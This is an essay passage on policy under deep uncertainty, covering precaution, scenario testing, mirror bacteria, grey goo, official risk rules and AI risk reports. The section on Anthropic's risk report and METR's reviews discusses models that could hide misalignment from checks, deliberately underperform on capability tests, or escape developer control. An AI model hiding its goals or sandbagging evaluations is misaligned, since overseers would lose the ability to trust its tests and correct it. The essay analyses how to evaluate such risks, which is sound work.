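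Giving up nuclear power is a precaution that has come to look worse with time. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster argued that the decision whether to use nuclear power should rest on the worst case, and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". Sunstein now finds the example badly out of date. Countries that gave up reactors often burned more coal, which kills people through air pollution every year and warms the climate. An analyst who considers only a reactor's worst case will miss these harms.

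The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to limit the principle to cases where it clearly implies what to do. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, one gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and another pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is plainly better. Gardiner borrowed Rawls's conditions for using maximin: nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. He added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change met these conditions, because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable.

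Sunstein objects that people rarely care so little about the cost. Very fast emission cuts could raise energy prices enough to push people into poverty. If avoiding a catastrophe really cost almost nothing, nobody would need a principle to decide to do it. Requiring a threat to be realistic also reintroduces probability, since calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

Despite these objections, Gardiner's test is still useful for the modest purpose of comparing measures against the same danger. Paying outside experts to test AI models before release comes close to meeting his conditions, since the public gives up little. A ban on advanced AI fails them because many people care a great deal about the medicines and income they might lose. Anyone who wants a ban therefore still needs an argument about probabilities.

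### Testing a plan against many futures

For over a decade, an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's official list of risks, and the country prepared for one. But people could spread Covid without having symptoms, and the plans had not allowed for that. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives this as an example of what can go wrong when governments predict the most likely disaster and prepare for it.

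Researchers at RAND developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan that officials are already considering and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of different futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

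RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures where rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. Officials could then concentrate on whether that combination was likely enough to justify paying for more recycling and conservation, without estimating probabilities for the futures in which the plan worked.

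Mengesha and colleagues applied similar principles to AI crises. They chose scenarios for loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. The scenarios for each danger differed in fixed ways, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then rated the abilities a government would need in each scenario and ranked those abilities under several decision rules.

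Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing how likely each crisis is or how cautious to be. But the ranking changed when the researchers counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Containing AI systems already in use then came first, and mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. The researchers rated just 13 of their 65 abilities, relied mostly on their own judgement, and describe the results as illustrative.

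The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the scenarios. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of needs was skewed towards it. Ranking an ability by the share of scenarios in which it helps gives every scenario equal weight. Adding ten cyberattacks to the list will therefore make cyber defence look more valuable, much as raising the estimated probability of a cyberattack would.

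Using every possible scenario isn't practical either. A review by Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, describes a study with 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as how fast it arrives and who leads. These features could combine in more than 15 million ways. The study used expert forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, so the result was only as reliable as the forecasts.

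### When it pays to wait

Sometimes a government can put off an expensive decision until it knows more. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and a dangerous system would do $1,000 trillion of damage unless somebody stopped it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $20 trillion. A permanent ban would cost $10 trillion in lost benefits, so it looks like the better choice.

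Now suppose that a year of tests, costing $0.5 trillion, could show whether the system is dangerous. The government would ban it only if the tests found a danger. If people use the system during that year, there is a 20% chance that a dangerous one does its damage before the results arrive. Pausing it for the year would avoid that and cost another $1 trillion. The expected costs, in trillions of dollars, are:

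| Policy | Tests always right | Tests miss half of dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 20 | 20 |
| Ban permanently now | 10 | 10 |
| Allow while testing | 4.7 | 12.6 |
| Pause while testing | 1.7 | 11.6 |

The expected loss from a temporary pause is about a sixth of that from an immediate ban if the tests are reliable. With poor tests, the pause is worse than the ban because the government is likely to approve a dangerous system. The pause is better than the ban as long as the tests miss fewer than about 42% of dangerous systems. If the tests were reliable and the chance of disaster during the test year were below 5%, allowing the system would have a lower expected loss than pausing it.

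The example assumes that governments can lift a pause when the tests find nothing. But governments may keep it out of habit or because rivals of the paused companies have come to depend on it. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it would reduce this problem.

How cautious a policy should be while estimates still differ depends on which mistake people can correct later. Heal and Millner describe a study by Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop that used Nordhaus's climate model with two possibilities, a catastrophic climate and a milder one. In the model, governments learned in 2085 which was true and could then change course. Under maximin, the best policy was to act at first as though the catastrophic possibility were true and relax later if it wasn't.

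Waiting has value only if useful evidence is likely to arrive. Heal and Millner wrote in 2014 that scientists' uncertainty about climate sensitivity had hardly changed in decades, and the range did not narrow until a few years later. A government that had decided in the 1980s to wait for a better estimate would have let emissions accumulate for more than thirty years. American guidance to regulators lists delay as an option when data are lacking, but also warns that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that the missing data often make those costs impossible to calculate.

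Officials can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives, as the asteroid network did with its 1% threshold. AI companies have adopted similar "if-then commitments". A company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain that ability. But Mengesha and colleagues report that thresholds differ substantially between companies, that outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to override voluntary promises. A government that wanted to rely on such triggers would need its own tests and would have to decide beforehand who could order a company to stop.

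Monitoring is easier to justify than most restrictions because it is cheap. A $100 million programme that removed only a thousandth of the risk of losing a tenth of humanity would break even if the probability of that loss were about 1 in 100,000. It would also improve the evidence for later, more expensive decisions.

### Policies for a low risk and a high one

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Governments can justify such a policy without calculating a break-even probability. Suppose better computer security costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion in losses from ordinary crime. It is worth buying even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, and any protection against one is an additional benefit. People with very different risk estimates can support it, and nobody has to give up a freedom because of someone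 else's forecast.

Their reader's reply, that policies should also help if the risk is high, points to two limits of this approach. First, a policy can be worthwhile at any level of risk and still be far too small. Suppose the security programme removes a thousandth of the AI risk. If the risk is 6%, the programme would prevent about $0.6 trillion of expected loss, while the $10 trillion measure would prevent $59 trillion. Second, a government that looked only at policies that are worthwhile at zero risk would never consider the $10 trillion measure.

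A policy that helps when the risk is low may do harm when it is high. For example, if AI poses little danger, encouraging companies to release open models could spread the benefits and let more researchers look for faults. But nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded if the danger turns out to be serious.

The same check applies to measures that campaigners favour. At a risk of 0.01%, the $10 trillion measure would prevent only $0.1 trillion of expected loss, a hundredth of its cost. Its supporters therefore need evidence that the risk is above 1%, or a much cheaper version of the measure. Meanwhile, a government could fund the security programme and the monitoring, and plan how it would carry out the expensive measure if the evidence for a higher risk became stronger.

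## Which scenarios to admit into official decisions

Before doing a cost-benefit calculation, somebody has to decide which dangers to include. Floods and factory explosions are easy to include because they keep happening. When a danger has never happened and nobody can estimate its probability, officials can only judge the argument for taking it seriously.

### Arguments from a bare possibility

Some arguments go straight from the claim that something could happen to a conclusion about what to do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls these "mere possibility arguments". He studied them during the debate over nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared implants that control people's minds, and some enthusiasts expected tiny machines to bring frozen bodies back to life.

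Some arguments from a merely possible harm are sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but a bystander is right to say that it might be, and the visitor loses nothing by putting it down. Stopping research on tiny drug carriers because they might prove toxic after years of use is different. The carriers might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so people could die if the research stopped.

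People can invent as many merely possible scenarios as they like. For example, almost any action or failure to act could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Officials who consider only the scenarios others have raised will give the most weight to whoever has campaigned hardest, while those who look for more may notice only the ones that support their existing views. Hansson proposes two tests to prevent these mistakes, both of which involve searching for rival scenarios.

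The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. Critics of nanotechnology worried that armies would use insect-sized flying robots as weapons. But the same robots could gather intelligence, and governments that know what their rivals are doing may be less likely to start a war. The critics could answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and defenders could reply that spying robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

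The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between those who have new inventions and those who don't. Any useful invention might do that, including whatever would receive the money instead, so this is no argument against nanotechnology in particular. Hansson applies the same test to promises. Supporters said that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but nobody knew whether that would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else.

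Hansson counts two possibilities as tied if nobody can tell which is more plausible. This lets people use the tests without estimating probabilities, but it makes the result depend on how much they have investigated. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can't tell whether a new drug is more likely to cure or to kill, but a week of reading might settle it. A tie between two bare possibilities is therefore a reason to investigate them before ignoring either.

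### What can break the tie

Hansson's tests, together with the earlier disputes about colliders and AI, suggest four things to ask of a scenario that has no reliable probability:

1. **Does it have a mechanism consistent with known science?** Every step from the technology to the harm should be possible as far as anyone knows, and the account should be detailed enough for a critic to attack the weakest step.
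2. **Does the evidence favour the disaster over its opposite?** An observation that would be just as likely if there were no danger is worthless as evidence, however alarming it looks.
3. **Could people undo the harm?** Hansson takes an uncertain danger more seriously if it is new, has no limits in space or time, and interferes with a complex system that is in balance.
4. **What would count against it?** The people giving the warning should name a result that would make them less worried, preferably one that somebody could get without running the risk.

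A high score on the third test can't make up for failing the first, since anyone can describe an irreversible disaster. As with any warning, a minor precaution needs less support than a burdensome one.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and said that nobody should make one. They gave no probability. Kate Adamala, the first author, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

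Their mechanism starts with the immune system, which detects bacteria largely through molecules that fit together. Immune cells also cut up foreign proteins with enzymes and display the pieces to other cells. A mirror bacterium's reversed molecules would fit badly, and the enzymes couldn't cut most of its proteins. It might therefore multiply in the body without provoking much of an immune response. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it.

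A sceptic can use the same mismatch to argue that mirror bacteria would be harmless. Many dangerous bacteria invade by binding to particular molecules on human cells or by releasing toxins that act on them, and mirror versions of those binding molecules and toxins wouldn't work. Much of the food around the bacteria would also have the wrong handedness for them. So far this is the kind of tie Hansson described, because the same fact supports both a prediction of disaster and the opposite prediction.

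The scientists used evidence about ordinary infections to decide between the two scenarios. People with certain immune defects can die from common bacteria that have no special means of attacking humans and only have to grow. Some bacteria can grow on nutrients such as glycerol, which are identical to their mirror images. Experiments have also found that mirror proteins provoke weak immune responses. This evidence supports the disaster better than the harmless alternative, though nobody knows how fast a mirror bacterium would grow in blood or soil.

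The scenario rates high on irreversibility. Doctors might be able to treat some patients with suitable antibiotics, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant, and the bacteria could evolve as they spread. The scientists also allowed for contrary evidence, saying that mirror organisms should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers could look for some of that evidence safely, for instance by giving ordinary bacteria only the nutrients in blood that a mirror bacterium could use. If the bacteria starved, the warning would be much weaker.

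Hansson's test of alternative causes also weakens the case for making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror bacterium could produce them cheaply. But chemists can already make many of them without any organism, so we would lose some benefit by giving up the bacterium, but far less than by giving up the medicines.

Scientists discussed the warning about mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, notes that the subject has spread well beyond the group that raised it. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want the research banned or at least heavily restricted.

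Officials still have to decide where restrictions on mirror life should begin. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life would be a very bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might think. One difficult case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It would help chemists make mirror drugs, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

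There is probably time to settle this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The warning passes all four tests well enough to justify a ban on making the organism, because people would give up little. The case for banning the chemistry is weaker, because the chemistry is useful now and can't spread by itself.

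### Self-replicating nanomachines

The American engineer Eric Drexler described an older fear in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Suppose a machine the size of a large molecule can build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After ten hours there would be 36 doublings, giving

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

The self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of material first. People called this outcome "grey goo", and it became one of the best-known objections to nanotechnology.

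The arithmetic is right, but it applies to anything that doubles, including bacteria. Bacteria haven't consumed the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The scenario would pass the first test only if someone could explain how to build a machine that gathers materials and energy in the open environment and copies itself faster than anything could stop it.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined self-replicating nanomachines in *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), a report the British government had commissioned. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and little interest in developing them. Nobody knew how to make an autonomous self-copying machine of any size, let alone one too small to see. They concluded that regulators didn't need to spend time on the danger.

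Drexler himself soon played down this scenario. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories using nanotechnology wouldn't need free-roaming replicators and that nobody would build one by accident, though they thought someone might build one on purpose.

Grey goo would be at least as irreversible as a plague of mirror bacteria, but that was almost the only reason to count it in official decisions. The evidence for it was much weaker. A mirror bacterium would copy a design that already works, and chemists have made some of its parts, including mirror versions of enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. Drexler's replicator had no working design to copy, and nobody had made any of its parts.

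The grey goo scenario did better on the fourth test, because people could say what to watch for. Robert Freitas calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000) that machines eating all life on Earth would give off a lot of heat. They would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, and faster machines would be easier to detect. An earlier sign would be an artificial machine that could copy itself from common materials in a laboratory. If someone built one, officials would have good reason to reconsider the subject.

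The 2004 report took some worries about nanotechnology seriously. Particles small enough to enter cells were already in use, some had proved toxic in experiments, and carbon nanotubes resembled asbestos fibres in shape. The two academies recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, and that factories and laboratories assume they were hazardous until tests showed otherwise. No one had a probability for this danger either, but there was some evidence for it and a mechanism by which it could cause harm.

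### What official rules require

Governments have their own tests for admitting a scenario, and some would exclude mirror bacteria whatever the quality of the argument.

The UK's National Risk Register lists the most serious emergencies the country might face. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. They then place the scenario in one of five probability bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. They assess the probability over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two for deliberate attacks.

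Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Mirror bacteria would be excluded on timing alone if they are at least ten years off. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might meet the likelihood threshold. LEAP's experts put its probability at 0.08% by 2030 even with slow progress, or about 1 in 5,600 a year, which is 18 times the minimum. But the British system treats AI mainly as a long-term influence on other dangers, and a forecast that high doesn't give AI its own entry as a sudden emergency.

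A short horizon makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare but works poorly for deciding what to prevent. The best time to stop a mirror bacterium is before anyone can make one, but the rule excludes it during that time. The official Covid inquiry also criticised Britain's reliance on a single scenario for each danger and recommended considering a wider range.

American regulators follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing a regulation's costs and benefits. The office issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 version. That version requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, preferably with probability distributions, for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more. When scientists know too little for that, analysts may present several plausible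 scenarios without assigning a probability to each. A regulator could therefore include mirror bacteria in an analysis without making up a probability.

The reversal made distant disasters count for less. Regulators discount future harms, treating a dollar of damage next year as slightly less important than a dollar today. The 2023 version set a rate of 2%, falling for the distant future, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A disaster that does $1 trillion of damage in 100 years counts as about $138 billion at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and only $1.2 billion at 7%. The 2003 version lets analysts add a lower rate if a rule affects future generations, but the standard rates can make a catastrophe hard to notice in the results even when the analysis formally includes it.

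Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers and write scenarios for them. They must estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, but they can use words such as "unlikely" instead of percentages. A company can't leave out loss of control just because nobody can calculate its probability.

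California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold for the size of the harm instead. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing one of a few things listed in the law, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers have to publish how they assess such risks, but the law sets no minimum probability.

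| Rule | What a scenario needs | How likelihood comes in |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | A reasonable worst case, soon enough to count | A probability band |
| US Circular A-4 (2003 version) | A link to the costs or benefits of a regulation | A distribution if possible, otherwise plausible scenarios |
| EU code of practice | One of four named dangers, or another the company identifies | A percentage range or a category |
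| California's SB 53 | A listed path to harm above the threshold | Only the words "foreseeable and material" |

California's definition comes closest to accepting a plausible path to harm, but a company could still call loss of control unforeseeable and an official could disagree. The definition also applies only to single incidents. If AI agents carried out a hundred unconnected thefts of $20 million each, none would meet the threshold, even though the losses would total $2 billion. Because 51 serious injuries and the end of humanity both count as catastrophic, officials need some other way to decide which to work on first.

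### The dispute over evidence-based policy

SB 53 followed a report to California's governor by academics, several of whom also wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) in *Science*. In that article, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more of it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

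Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had attacked the slogan a few months earlier in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Harms that have already happened are easier to measure than unprecedented ones, and AI companies control much of the information and fund much of the research. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

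The comparison with tobacco supports disclosure rules for AI companies better than it supports policies based on the risk of human extinction. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm, so the obvious remedy was to make them disclose it. AI companies may also know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and a duty to report test results and accidents would reveal them. But no company has evidence that establishes the probability of human extinction, and the tobacco case doesn't show how to make policy without such evidence.

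The two groups agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for governments that want better evidence, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Several overlap with what Bommasani and colleagues proposed. In their report to the governor, the California academics accepted modelling and historical comparison as evidence and did not insist on waiting for a disaster. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm.

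That example is easier than most because physicists understand nuclear weapons very well. The two sides would still have to decide what to do about a danger with a plausible mechanism but little other evidence, and a rule that officials should follow the evidence doesn't help them decide. The policies both sides support are a sensible start because they cost little and would produce the evidence both sides want. A restriction on building or releasing models would cost much more and need its own justification.

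### Testing a claim that the risk is low

Claims of safety should have to pass the same tests as warnings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It divides the argument into claims and rates the likelihood of most of them in words rather than numbers. One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company hasn't noticed.

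Four weaker claims support the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". They concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself. Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they could fail separately. To the extent that they all depend on noticing bad behaviour, a model that hid it well would undermine all four at once.

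METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

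That last doubt is a failure on the second test. Suppose someone initially estimates a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would pass the company's checks 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 8.6%. If it would pass just 5% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 0.6%. A report can list many passed checks and still provide little evidence about the danger, because the value of a pass depends on how often a dangerous model would fail.

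The argument from limited abilities does better. It has a clear mechanism, since a model can't carry out a plan that is beyond it, and people can test for the necessary skills. However, a model might deliberately do badly on those tests, and Anthropic lists hidden abilities among its report's limitations. The argument also stops holding as models improve, so a company that relies on it needs a replacement ready by then.

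Anthropic has at least changed its assessment in response to evidence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in August. An outsider can't tell from these labels how much the estimated risk changed. The company also became less reassuring about one kind of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During those months, its earlier assurance had relied partly on protection that wasn't fully working.

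METR also separates a conclusion from the support for it in its other reviews of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's February claim that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests also suggested that the model couldn't do such work.

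In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, this time for the models of mid-July. But it also said that those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Naming a threshold in advance is a good way to pass the fourth test, but it only works if people can agree when a model has crossed it.

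Outside reviews have limits too. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because the public may never learn of reviews that a company blocked. METR had much more access for the November review, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

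### Having insurers price other people's scenarios

People who write disaster scenarios may become attached to them, and companies have an interest in low estimates. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the work. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would then repeat the process, learning from each other. The aim is to inform judgement, whether or not anyone sells insurance.

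The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The US government describes hypothetical attacks to insurers and requires them to estimate their losses. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The instructions give the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind, so insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover there.

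Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only past losses will assign no losses to the last two groups. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, where nobody can price them. If underwriters gave a new scenario a 1-in-200 chance per year and an average loss of $400 billion, it would add $2 billion to the expected yearly loss. Pricing can also calm people, because an underwriter may give a frightening story a very low probability once its details are written down.

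It is important in this scheme to keep the writers and underwriters apart. Writers who knew that underwriters would ignore unlikely stories might write only familiar ones, and underwriters who had invented a story might overestimate its chances. The scenarios also mustn't overlap, or the decision-makers will count the same event, such as a cyberattack, twice.

The terrorism example supports only half of the proposal. Insurers following the instructions for the Atlanta bomb assume it explodes and estimate the cost, so they don't have to say how likely an explosion is. Estimating damage from a known bomb in a known place is also much easier than estimating what an AI system might do with abilities that no system has yet. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism because they couldn't price it, and the market recovered with a government promise to share the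 largest losses.

Underwriters also have no special knowledge of disasters without precedent. They are used to staking money on their estimates and learning when they were wrong, which disciplines them more than most forecasters. But that discipline disappears if nobody sells a policy, and it could never apply to extinction. Their detailed scenarios could even mislead them, because vivid details make a story seem more likely than it is.

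The method looks most useful for large but survivable disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. A government could try it on those first and include some scenarios with known rates, such as hurricanes of a certain strength, without telling the underwriters which ones were tests. If the underwriters priced the test scenarios badly from a written description, officials would have little reason to trust their prices for AI scenarios.
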